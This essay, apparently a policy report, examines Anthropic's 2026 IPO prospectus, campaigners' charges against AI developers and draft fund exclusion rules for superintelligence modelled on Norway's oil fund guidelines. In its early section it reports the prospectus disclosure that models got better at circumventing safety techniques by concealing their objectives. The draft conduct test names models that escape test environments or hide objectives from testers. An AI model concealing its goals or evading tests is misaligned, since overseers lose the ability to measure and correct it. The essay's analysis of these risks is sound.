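Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Ortutay counts 93 of its 335 pages as risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which had listed in June. Mills's chart in Axios puts the risk factors at 69,800 words for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, and 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Quantinuum does not threaten humanity, yet its section is almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, so the length is weak evidence of candour.

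In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" "have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others. These concerns are about sufficiently advanced systems that lack appropriate safeguards. Anthropic did not say that its products will cause a catastrophe, and campaigners who call the passage a confession are leaving out those conditions, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out.

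Other parts of the filing are more specific. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It said the models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned one could undermine that work. It also said the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. In a draft that reporters saw in September, the company also said the returns on safety spending were unclear (*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

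State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would translate extinction into regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. They did so only in part. The existential language remained, but many of the passages around it end by describing harm to the business.

Anthropic's prospectus also lists public hostility as a risk. Before the prospectus was published, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the company would treat backlash as a key risk. Gizmodo found nothing comparable in SpaceX's prospectus. The published version warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could set off "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. It also lists the controversy over data centres' use of land, water and power. These warnings show that Anthropic's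 lawyers considered financial losses from stigma plausible enough to mention. They don't prove that managers worry about disgrace, because companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### What the share price can and cannot show

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. On 18 November it sold 980 million of them at $83, raising $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a private sale at the same price, to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, raised another $26 billion, and that the listing was the largest on record. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. A day later they closed at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price.

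Ten weeks of warnings, some from Anthropic's own staff and some in its own prospectus, did not stop investors from funding the company on a record scale, contrary to the expectation that fear alone would deter them.

We can't tell whether the warnings raised the price. Anthropic's business was already booming. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts its revenue in May at $47 billion a year, for a company about five years old. If Coxon had kept quiet, investors might still have paid $83, or they might have paid $95. No similar company listed at the same time for comparison. SpaceX comes closest, but it also launches rockets. Its shares rose 19% on their first day, and Anthropic's rose 17%. If anything, this counts against the idea that talk of extinction excites buyers, but one pair of companies can't support much of a conclusion.

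The price range is an even worse guide to the warnings' effect. Bankers set the range after sounding out investors who had already heard the warnings, so the $70 to $78 range already reflected any effect, good or bad. Selling at $83 shows only that demand exceeded the bankers' estimate. Anthropic received none of the first-day gain, which went to those who had bought at $83.

Campaigners should also be wary of crediting public criticism with a fall in a company's share price. The fall from $111.50 to $88.91 came just after a group of scientists and campaigners published a statement against the company, but new listings often swing this much in their first days.

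### A study that could tell

Event studies are the standard tool. A researcher uses past data to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then takes the days around a warning and subtracts the predicted return from the actual one. What remains is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share price follows the market and α is its usual drift. Anthropic only began trading on 19 November, so nobody can estimate either until it has had some months of ordinary trading.

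One warning would not be enough to detect an effect on the share price. If the share moves about 4% on a typical day for unrelated reasons, that noise comes to about 7% over three days (4 × √3). If a warning shifts the price by 2%, a researcher would have to average about fifty warnings before the effect reached twice its standard error.

Rival firms can serve as controls only for charges that don't include them. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI can't be a control for his resignation. If a charge named only Anthropic, a researcher could compare its shares with Alphabet's or Microsoft's, although both companies own some Anthropic stock, so the charge would slightly affect their shares too. Campaigners could help by choosing the release dates of their statements at random, which would stop them from coinciding with product launches or listings.

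One possible source of data for September is the betting site Polymarket. Two days before Coxon resigned, its traders gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion or more on its first day of trading. The company closed that day at $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That value reflects everything that happened in between, but the hourly odds on 8 and 9 September would show whether traders expected the warnings to raise or lower the valuation.

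Survey experiments would get closer to the prestige question. A researcher could give several hundred fund managers the same page of accounts for an AI company, adding a randomly chosen paragraph of criticism or none, and ask them to divide a sum between that company and others. The researcher should then ask separately how capable they think the company is and whether they would mind telling their clients that they held it. If Vinsel's worry is right, criticism that stresses the danger should raise both the capability score and the allocation. If his critics are right, the capability score may rise while the allocation falls. Some participants should invest real money, since people may choose differently when the money is imaginary. The experiment could also vary who makes the charge, since a departing engineer may impress fund managers more than a campaigner would.

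### Danger, deceit, recklessness, consent

Until somebody runs such a study, campaigners have to rely on argument to choose their words. Most of them object to these companies because of the danger ("this company may build something that kills everyone"), and they can quote Anthropic's own staff in support. But this charge is also the most flattering to the companies, and it rests on a probability, whereas "Body Bags" had a daily death toll. Anyone using it should include Hubinger's caveat about current models, because listeners who discover the omission will distrust the rest.

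*The MisAnthropic Statement* mainly accuses Anthropic of deceit. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 18 November, the day before trading began. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI yet "races to build it first", and that it courts investors, employees and the public with "safety branding" while weakening its pledges. The centre's specific complaints, described by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, include a February change to Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause on its own, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

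People can check a charge of hypocrisy against one company, and they can believe it without believing in superintelligence. That explains why the list of names includes both Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. But Verdon is very unlikely to sign a call to stop. A coalition against one company's hypocrisy will break up when asked to oppose the pursuit of superintelligence as a whole.

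The comparison with tobacco is also loose, because cigarette companies manufactured doubt about a danger they knew of, whereas Anthropic devoted 93 pages to its risks. The signatories can instead allege a gap between Anthropic's promises and its conduct. Anthropic answers that it supports a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to slow down together. If campaigners punish only broken promises, a rival that never made any will escape, and companies will learn to promise less. The accused company can also settle the charge by restoring its pledge.

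Coxon's phrase, "gambling with our lives", accuses the companies of recklessness, and I think it handles the prestige problem better than the other two. It describes people who cannot control what they are making, which no investor wants to hear about an engineering company. Anthropic has come close to conceding the point, telling investors that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. In its defence, Amodei told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour and is choosing perhaps 90 for safety. But he put the earlier speed at 60, so by his own comparison the company is going 50% faster than before. A company that really did slow down would have a good answer to this charge, and most campaigners would welcome that.

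The last charge is that nobody outside the company agreed to the risk. Direct Message News argues that investors can buy a share of the gains, but nobody can pay to escape the harm. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports a similar appeal from opponents of the listing. This charge does not flatter the company. It also works even if the probability of harm is low, since people resent a stranger imposing even a small risk on their children for profit, and it fits the demand for "strong public buy-in" in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

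The weakness of the charge that companies are acting without public consent is that people never vote on most technologies, and a company can reply that elected governments consent on everyone's behalf. If Washington starts approving frontier models before release, that reply will get much stronger.

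## Writing an exclusion rule that covers superintelligence development

A fund manager who accepts one of these charges still needs a written rule, because a fund has to hold every company to the same standard and explain the result to its members. Norway's state-owned oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, for years used an unusually detailed set of exclusion rules, and their wording is a good starting point.

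### How the Norwegian rules worked

The Norwegian government repealed its *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) in November 2025. Under them, a five-member Council on Ethics investigated companies and made recommendations to Norges Bank, the central bank, which runs the fund and took the decisions.

Some criteria depended only on what a company made. The fund could not hold a company that, directly or through a business it controlled, produced tobacco, or developed or produced weapons that "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use". The list included nuclear weapons, antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions and the "key components" of such weapons. A company could not avoid exclusion by showing that it was careful or that its government had placed the order. Because the clause covered development as well as production, the Bank could exclude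 a company before it had delivered anything.

Coal needed a different approach, since many power companies burn some of it alongside other fuels. The Bank could exclude a mining or power company that got 30% or more of its income from thermal coal, or based 30% or more of its operations on it. To cover very large companies for which coal was only a small part of the business, it could also exclude any that mined more than 20 million tonnes a year or could generate more than 10,000 megawatts from coal. The Bank also had to consider a company's plans, so a utility that was already closing its coal plants might not be excluded.

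The remaining criteria concerned conduct. The Bank could exclude a company if there was an "unacceptable risk" that it contributed to serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption, several other wrongs or, as a catch-all, "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". An unacceptable risk is a lower bar than proof. The Bank could weigh the likelihood and severity of future violations and how closely the company was connected to them. In doubtful cases it could put the company under observation. Before excluding or observing a company, it had to consider whether using its shareholder votes would work better.

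In *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* (2026), the economist Sigve Tjøtta traces the thinking behind these rules to a government committee that reported in 2003. He writes that the committee compared a shareholder to someone who holds the door open for a bank robber and shares the guilt, even if the robber could have opened it alone. The committee wanted to keep the fund out of future wrongs rather than punish past ones. That reasoning suits a rule on superintelligence, where all the harm lies in the future. Tjøtta objects that the robbery in the comparison has already happened, while the company's wrongdoing is only expected. His objection is stronger here because no company has ever built a superintelligence.

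### Why superintelligence is a poor fit

The weapons clause depends on whether a weapon does harm in normal use. A cluster bomb harms civilians when it works as its makers intended, but most campaigners fear that a superintelligence would do something its makers did not intend. A developer would say that normal use means curing diseases, and no finished system exists that anyone could examine to prove otherwise.

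A revenue threshold fails because no company has any revenue from superintelligence. A threshold based on all AI revenue would catch OpenAI for selling chatbots and coding tools, which few people want to ban. Training runs are also hard to classify, because a single run can produce a model that answers customers' questions next month and also helps engineers build its successor. Thermal coal can be identified as soon as it is mined, but it may take years to learn that a training run was a step towards superintelligence.

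The conduct clauses look more promising, but they depend on the company having violated a norm. When the Council on Ethics assessed companies linked to Israeli settlements in the West Bank, it started from the position that the settlements violate international law. No law forbids building superintelligence. The 2003 committee was looking for principles that people accept for different reasons, such as the principle that stealing is wrong, which almost everyone agrees on. The 64% support in the Future of Life Institute's poll is well short of that level of agreement.

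A fund could use the catch-all, and some campaigners will prefer it because it requires no definition of superintelligence. But it would leave the decision to a handful of experts, with little to stop them from excluding more companies, whereas a clause written for superintelligence can at least specify its limits. When the Norwegian fund dropped the bulldozer maker Caterpillar, finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the same reasoning could exclude every large technology company, according to Tjøtta.

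### Four tests

The four tests below cover what a company says it wants, how much computing power it uses, how it behaves and what it sells to others. They share a definition based on the *Statement*:

> Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, whatever the company calls it.

**Declared aim**

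> The fund shall not invest in a company that, itself or through an entity it controls, aims to develop superintelligence. A company has this aim if, within the past 24 months, it has said so in a filing or official publication, or its chief executive or head of AI research has said so in public. A promise that the system will be safe or controllable does not exempt the company.

**Compute**

> The fund shall not invest in a company that, itself or through an entity it controls, has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose AI model within the past 24 months. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the computing used to produce training data, even if the company spreads the work over several runs. The fund shall review this threshold every year.

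**Conduct**

> The fund may exclude a company, or place it under observation, if there is an unacceptable risk that the company (a) uses AI systems to do most of the work of designing, running and judging the experiments that improve its most capable general-purpose models, or (b) continues to train or use a general-purpose model after learning that it has escaped a test environment or hidden its objectives from testers. The fund shall not do so if the company has published the point at which it would stop and an outside body with no members appointed by AI developers has tested its safeguards and published the results.

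**Supply**

> The fund may exclude a company that knowingly supplies key components, directly or through a cloud provider, to a company excluded under another test, for as long as the supply continues. Key components are chips designed for training AI models and data-centre capacity reserved for such training. Buildings, electricity and general-purpose equipment are not key components. This test does not extend to the supplier's own suppliers.

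An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so large developers already have to work out whether they cross it. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip achieves 40% of that in practice, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in about a month.

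The table shows the results of the tests for nine companies. The Chinese developer is Alibaba, whose shares foreign funds can buy. The medical company, which is imaginary, trains models to read scans. "Missed" means that a company seems to be pursuing superintelligence but the test would not cover it.

| Company | Declared aim | Compute | Conduct | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Missed, if the fund goes by the company's vocabulary | Probably caught | Probably caught | Not a supplier |
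| OpenAI | Caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Not a supplier |
| Alphabet | Missed, if the fund goes by the company's vocabulary | Probably caught | Unclear | Caught |
| Microsoft | Caught | Unclear | Unclear | Caught |
| Meta | Caught | Probably caught | Unclear | Not a supplier |
| Nvidia | Left out | Perhaps caught wrongly | Left out | Caught |
| Safe Superintelligence | Caught | Probably missed | Probably missed | Not a supplier |
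| Alibaba | Caught | Probably missed | Probably missed | Unclear |
| Medical-AI company | Left out | Left out | Left out, but looser wording would catch it wrongly | Left out |

### What companies say

The declared-aim test is the easiest to apply because the evidence is public. Meta and Microsoft have named teams after superintelligence, and the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Altman wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was above all a superintelligence research company, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

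Anthropic's prospectus refers to the best frontier intelligence, and Amodei has preferred the phrase "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Google DeepMind usually describes its goal as artificial general intelligence. A rule that covered only companies using the word "superintelligence" would therefore miss two of the strongest developers, which is why the definition ends with "whatever the company calls it". The fund would then have to decide whether Amodei's "smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields" amounts to outperforming all humans on essentially all tasks, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

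The definition also avoids excluding companies that use the word "superintelligence" for narrower systems. In 2025 Microsoft published research on "medical superintelligence", meaning a system that diagnoses difficult cases better than doctors do. A hospital supplier that copied the phrase would not be excluded, since reading scans is one cognitive task among thousands. However, the definition would catch a start-up that promises superintelligence in its mission statement but rents just a few chips, and excluding it would only embarrass the fund.

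A company can evade the test by no longer saying publicly that it is pursuing superintelligence. If Altman says nothing more of the kind, his 2025 remark will drop out of the 24-month window in June 2027. But these companies announce the ambition partly to attract engineers and investors, so the stigma would still do some harm to a company whose chief executive could no longer state it publicly.

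### Counting operations

The compute test, like the absolute thresholds for coal, has the advantage that nobody has to work out what share of a company's business is involved. A large enough training run by Alphabet counts, whatever else the company does.

But compute is a worse measure of harm than tonnes of coal. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026) argues that the relationship between the volume of computing and its effects is "much less linear" than it is for carbon, since the effects also depend on how people deploy AI and how society responds. It adds that computing has benefits too. Nvidia, for example, trains its own general-purpose models and gives many of them away, partly to encourage people to buy its chips, and a large enough training run would put it on the list as a developer.

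The test also misses developers that train capable models with relatively little computing. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model it released at the end of 2024. At the 40% rate above, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Microsoft's first large model of its own, in 2025, used about 15,000 H100s, which would have needed more than six months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Both companies may have trained far larger models since. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed threshold will no longer catch its developer. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would eventually catch companies with no interest in superintelligence, which is a reason to keep the words "general-purpose" and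 review the number every year.

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so the fund would have to rely on outside estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of two or three. A company could also keep its training runs modest and get its results by running thousands of copies of a model at once. The compute test would miss this because it counts only training, even though the definition of superintelligence covers a group of systems working together. Extending the test to the computing used to run models would cover every company with a popular chatbot.

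### What companies do

Critics worry less about big models than about companies that let AI build its successors without knowing how to control them, and the conduct test comes closest to addressing that worry. Anthropic has told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, and Altman announced in 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher. Zuckerberg wrote the same year that Meta had seen glimpses of its systems improving themselves. By then, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests algorithms, had sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, but it cut total training time by only about 1%.

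Those examples show why the words "most of the work" matter. With them, the rule covers a laboratory where agents choose, run and judge nearly every experiment, but not one where agents save 1% of the work. The fund has to judge the cases in between, and companies will try to avoid exclusion by keeping an engineer who clicks "approve". The fund should therefore ask how often people reject or change what the agents propose.

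This test needs the words "general-purpose" too. A medical company whose programmers use AI agents to tune a model that reads scans is, strictly speaking, automating AI research. Without that limit, the test would cover a large part of the software industry within a year or two.

The clause about safeguards is the easiest part to abuse. If it had required only "stated safeguards", every frontier developer would pass, since they all publish policies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticizes the White House's recent accord with AI companies for letting them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Similarly, the Council on Ethics reports in *Work under the various criteria* that its investigations of factories showed that companies often have good guidelines that their actual working conditions do not reflect.

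This is why the rule requires an outside body. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organization, which may soon be an obvious candidate. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. That authority has industry members on its board, so a copy of it would not qualify under the rule as drafted. Some investors will find this too strict, because few people outside the companies know enough to test a frontier model. A fund could compromise by accepting a body on which outsiders hold the majority, but it should decide this before the companies ask.

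Under this test, OpenAI would get some credit for its September pause, because clause (b) applies only to companies that carry on. Anthropic would have trouble meeting the requirement to publish a stopping point, because it dropped its commitment to pause.

### What suppliers sell

Norway's weapons clause covered makers of key components, and the Council on Ethics still used it in 2025 to recommend excluding two companies over nuclear weapons parts. That year, under its broader conduct criteria, the Council also recommended excluding Caterpillar, because bulldozers it had sold to the US authorities were modified for military use and then used to destroy Palestinian property. It recommended excluding five Israeli banks as well, because they helped finance settlements.

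The case for excluding Nvidia seems strong by comparison, because it designs chips for training AI and knows what its largest customers want them for, whereas a bulldozer is a general-purpose machine. The case against is that the same chips also train the scan readers, and that Nvidia sells to nearly everyone. The supply test would also cover Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to developers. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, counts these four among seven companies that make up about a fifth of a leading world share index. Selling all four would be a much larger decision for a fund than selling Anthropic.

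For that reason the draft uses "may" and covers only the first link in the supply chain. Otherwise the fund would have to exclude the manufacturers that make Nvidia's chips, then the suppliers of their machines, and so on until it owned very little. A supplier could get around the rule by selling through a distributor and claiming not to know who the buyer was, so "knowingly" is weak unless the fund also asks the supplier to find out who the buyer is, as Motorola's compliance manual asked its plants to do for mines.

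### Separate companies on paper

Companies could evade all four tests through their corporate structure. The draft follows the Norwegian wording and covers entities a company controls, so Alphabet could not avoid exclusion by making Google DeepMind a subsidiary. But Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI without controlling it, and Meta could move its superintelligence lab into a joint venture in which it held 49%.

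The Council on Ethics has assessed this kind of separation before. It had two companies under observation for their partnership with a state-owned telecoms company in Myanmar, where the state spies on users. According to the Council, the companies reported that they had ring-fenced their organization and finances from the state-owned business, and the Council took this, together with their new human rights checks, as evidence of progress. A ring-fence can be a real remedy when it cuts a company off from the wrongdoing, but a lab that still gets its money, chips and customers from its former parent is separate in name only. A fund could cover this case by adding "or to which it supplies most of the funding or computing power" after "an entity it controls".

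### Using the tests together

The tests produce different errors. Together, the declared-aim and compute tests catch all seven developers in the table and rarely flag other companies. A cautious fund could use those two tests to decide which companies to question, and exclude only those that also fail the conduct test. This would avoid most wrongful exclusions and base each exclusion on something the company did.

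This rule would still let a fund hold a company that openly pursues superintelligence, as long as the company has a stopping point and outside testers. Campaigners who want development to stop will object to that. Their position requires excluding any company that meets the declared-aim test, as with nuclear weapons, where good management does not exempt a company. Which version a fund should adopt depends on whether it thinks building superintelligence is wrong in itself or wrong only when done carelessly.

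Tjøtta would say that this shows the problem with written rules in general. He argues that people sense that something is wrong before they can explain why, and that clever reasoning from rules can justify nearly any exclusion. He would replace the criteria with a jury of twelve Norwegians, chosen by lot, who would vote in secret and give no reasons. Excluding a company would take ten votes. If each juror independently had a 64% chance of voting against an AI developer, based on the Future of Life Institute's poll of American adults, a jury would reach ten votes only about 14% of the time. Tjøtta also wants a new jury for each company, so OpenAI could be excluded and Anthropic not, purely by chance. A jury might give an exclusion more public legitimacy than a committee of professors could, but a company that received no reasons would not know how to get its name removed, and campaigners would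 lose their main means of changing its behaviour.

### Evidence

The fund also needs a rule about what it will believe:

> The fund shall exclude a company for its declared aim, computing or supply only if the company more likely than not meets the test. For exclusions based on conduct, the standard is an unacceptable risk. The fund may rely on company filings, official findings, independent technical estimates and testimony from employees whose identity it has verified. It shall send the company its draft reasons and allow 60 days for a reply. If the company does not answer a specific question about its training or research, in public or in confidence, the fund may assume the answer less favourable to the company.

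Filings deserve the most weight because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in them. But lawyers also list remote risks there, so a sentence in Anthropic's prospectus about what its models already do is better evidence than one about what they might do. A resignation letter like Coxon's is a good reason to open an inquiry, but the fund should look for a second source before acting on the letter. For the computing threshold, the fund could exclude a company if even the low end of an independent estimate exceeds it, and place the company under observation if only the high end does.

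Campaigners' lists can help identify companies, but they should not decide which ones are excluded. The Council on Ethics found such lists useful in its work on the West Bank but did not recommend excluding every company on them. Many lists included any company that had ever had a link to the conflict, while the Norwegian guidelines required a close and ongoing connection. The Council also could not always confirm that a company did what a list alleged. By the same reasoning, a thousand signatures on *The MisAnthropic Statement* are evidence of what the signatories think of Anthropic, not of what the company does.

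The last sentence of the draft matters most, because without it the rule would penalize openness. The rule would then exclude Anthropic for what the company disclosed to investors and pass Safe Superintelligence, which publishes very little. PAX dealt with the same problem by giving bad grades to companies that ignored its questionnaire. Companies will object that their training methods are trade secrets, and sometimes they will be right, so the draft lets them answer confidentially.

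### Getting off the list

The Norwegian guidelines required the Council on Ethics to keep public routines for reassessing excluded companies, which it described in a separate document. The Bank also published its decisions and kept a public list of exclusions. A rule meant to stigmatize needs all of this, because selling shares in secret doesn't hurt a company's reputation, and an exclusion that can't be lifted gives the company no reason to change.

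> The fund shall publish each exclusion, the reasons for it and the steps that would end it, and shall review it every year. It shall readmit a company excluded for its declared aim once the company's board publicly renounces that aim, unless the company still meets the compute or conduct test. It shall readmit a company excluded under the compute test after 24 months without a training run above the threshold. It shall readmit a company excluded for its conduct once it has stopped that conduct or met the conditions on safeguards, and a supplier once the supply has ended. The fund shall immediately exclude again any company that breaks its renunciation.

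A renunciation alone is not enough, because a company can easily abandon it. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted only seven years, so under the draft rule a fund also checks the company's computing and conduct. The 24-month period could be unfair to a company that has sincerely changed course, since it would stay on the exclusion list for two years after its last large training run. A fund could put such a company under observation in the meantime.

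Government approval is harder to deal with. A US government licence for a model that crosses the threshold would not meet the *Statement*'s conditions for lifting its prohibition. The Norwegian fund excluded makers of antipersonnel mines even though American law allowed the mines. But many trustees will feel that they should not overrule an elected government on a technical question, so a fund should decide in advance whether a licence would exempt a company from exclusion.

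### What investors have so far

Most of the work investors have done on AI concerns how to talk to companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews, covering 12 countries. Participants were asked what real-world aims investors could pursue and what would help. Most came from stewardship teams, the staff who meet companies and vote the fund's shares. People whose job is engagement will think of engagement first, so the roundtables give little indication of how many of the same funds would be willing to sell their shares.

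The largest organized effort has the same focus. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, convenes a coalition that began approaching technology companies in September 2022. Its *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports that the coalition includes 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets, and that 19 of the 44 companies it first targeted published AI principles. The coalition was concerned with bias, discrimination and privacy. In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion said it expects companies to publish principles and policies, have board oversight, show that the policies work in practice, and assess impact. Every frontier developer could meet the first of these demands immediately. Caldecott, who directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, calls the statement important but notes that it takes no position on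 the questions that divide investors. At a large conference of responsible investors that month, he heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what the policies should contain.

Individual funds have gone somewhat further. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), from the shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, collects the voting policies and written expectations of the first asset owners and managers to adopt them. Abrams, of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, describes a framework from the British pension manager Railpen that turns general principles about AI into specific demands on governance and disclosure. These documents give a fund reasons to vote against a director, but they were not written as pass-or-fail tests. A fund that used them that way would be excluding companies for inadequate documentation rather than for pursuing superintelligence.

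Silicon Boundaries, which Caldecott's Oxford Sustainable Finance Group runs with the research organization Theia Finance Labs, is the framework closest to the question of superintelligence. It is based on the idea that a society can absorb AI only up to a point, beyond which the instability AI causes outweighs its benefits. The first version names 45 such boundaries in nine categories, from political stability to the environment, but the group is still working out where the thresholds lie. On a draft reading, Anthropic's business affects the subjects of at least 20 of the 45 boundaries. This doesn't show that the company has crossed any of them, so a fund could not yet exclude anyone on this basis.

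The group's fifteen questions for investors are more immediately useful. Five concern frontier AI, including whether progress should be slowed and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Three concern the concentration of power, and seven the uses of AI, such as military work. Each question has two possible answers, but in practice certain answers tend to go together, and the group describes seven typical investors. The "safety first" investor is most concerned about catastrophe and loss of control, while the "growth first" investor worries about moving too slowly. Caldecott writes that investors can exclude a company on the basis of such beliefs. A board that answered the five frontier questions and matched the "safety first" type would already have most of the argument for the conduct test in its minutes.

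None of these initiatives asks investors to exclude a company for pursuing superintelligence, and probably no large fund does so yet. Caldecott finds that few investors have written down what they believe about AI. Some responsible investors have bought shares in an AI developer instead. According to Ellmen's *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (2026), the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for 250,000 Anthropic shares in 2024 because they thought the company's mission fitted theirs. The share price has since risen about fifty-fold. Ellmen now asks whether responsible investors should own AI companies at all, but the pressure on them comes largely from data centres. Two thirds of the institutional investors and intermediaries in a study by the fund manager Capital Group named the environmental effects of the AI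 boom as the most significant environmental, social and governance risk, according to Investment Week's *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (2026). A fund that excluded developers now would be more likely to cite electricity and water use than superintelligence, and the companies could then respond by building cleaner power stations.

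## Getting a large fund to adopt the rule and keep it

Norway's oil fund has refused to invest in makers of nuclear weapons since 2006, but in October 2026 a government committee proposed allowing most of them again. While no large fund has a rule against superintelligence, the Norwegian nuclear rule is the closest precedent. The fund is the largest state-owned fund, with shares in more than 7,000 companies, and other investors cite its guidelines when they write their own.

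### Holding the door

Hans Petter Graver, a law professor in Oslo, chaired the 2003 committee that compared a shareholder to a man who holds the door for a bank robber. As Tjøtta reconstructs the argument, the comparison works because the investor owns the shares voluntarily and to make money. Anyone who owns shares in a company they expect to commit serious wrongs therefore contributes to those wrongs, however small the stake.

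A fund can accept this argument even if it believes that selling its shares will change nothing, so its trustees don't have to decide whether the sale would hurt the company, the question that campaigners find hardest to answer. But the argument also gives a fund no reason to persuade others to disapprove of the company, since selling in silence is enough to stop being an accomplice. The Graver committee thought that the Norwegian fund's size and state ownership could lead other investors to follow it. Svein Gjedrem, the former central bank governor who chaired the 2026 committee, takes a narrower view. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026) quotes him as saying that the fund is not, has not been and should not be a fund for exerting influence.

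Besides objecting that the wrongdoing lies in the future, Tjøtta argues that even the robbery is less simple than it looks, because a court would ask whether the robber threatened the man at the door, whether the man knew the robber, and whether he took money for it. The court would acquit the man if there was reasonable doubt.

His better objection is that if owning part of a thief's business is complicity, then buying the stolen goods should be too, and Norwegian law does punish people who buy them. In 2016 the fund excluded Exxaro, a South African coal company founded to put mining assets into black ownership after apartheid. Exxaro sells most of its coal to the state power utility, which supplies electricity to the Norwegian embassy in Pretoria. The Graver committee answered that owners carry a special responsibility because their purpose is profit, while a customer may need the product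 for something legitimate.

That distinction is defensible, but it is awkward for AI. A ChatGPT subscriber gives OpenAI money to spend on its next model, while a fund that buys OpenAI shares from another investor gives the company none. By 2025 the Norwegian fund's managers were using Anthropic's Claude in their work. If the fund excluded Anthropic to avoid complicity, it would have to explain why it kept paying for Claude.

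### How Norway divided the work

The Norwegian government issued the first guidelines in 2004. The Ministry of Finance wrote the rules, parliament debated them, and the Council on Ethics investigated companies. The ministry made the final decision on the Council's recommendations until 2015, when Norges Bank took over. The people who judged companies were therefore separate from those who had to earn a return, and neither group answered to a minister on a particular case.

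According to *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the Council on Ethics assessed more than 1,000 cases in that period and was in contact with about 60 companies a year. The Bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation. It put seven companies under observation when the Council had wanted them excluded. Twenty companies had their exclusions lifted.

The Bank excluded another 65 companies under the coal rule without any recommendation from the Council. Tjøtta calculates that the Bank's written reasons for excluding the first batch of about 50, in 2016, averaged 17 words per company. The Bank had written to all of them and received five replies. He takes this as proof that precise rules turn ethics into clerical work. A campaigner might see it as an advantage, because a numerical rule needs few staff and leaves companies little to argue about. A threshold for computing power could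 work the same way if the fund could get the figures.

### Deciding what counts as part of a bomb

The nuclear rule is less mechanical than it looks, because the Council had to decide which components of a nuclear weapon were "key". A weapon has hundreds of specially made ones, and the Council thought it impractical to exclude the makers of all of them. In 2005 it concluded that testing warheads and upgrading weapon systems counted as contributing to production. Boeing and Northrop Grumman were among the first companies excluded.

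The fund then excluded BAE Systems, the British arms company, in January 2018. According to a submission to the Gjedrem committee by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, ICAN (2026), the reason was that BAE maintained and upgraded American Trident and Minuteman III missiles, whose only function is to carry nuclear warheads. The rule did not cover submarines until it was revised in 2021. In 2024 the fund dropped General Dynamics, which builds American missile submarines, and Larsen & Toubro, which builds Indian ones. ICAN counts fourteen companies now excluded for nuclear work, ten of them American.

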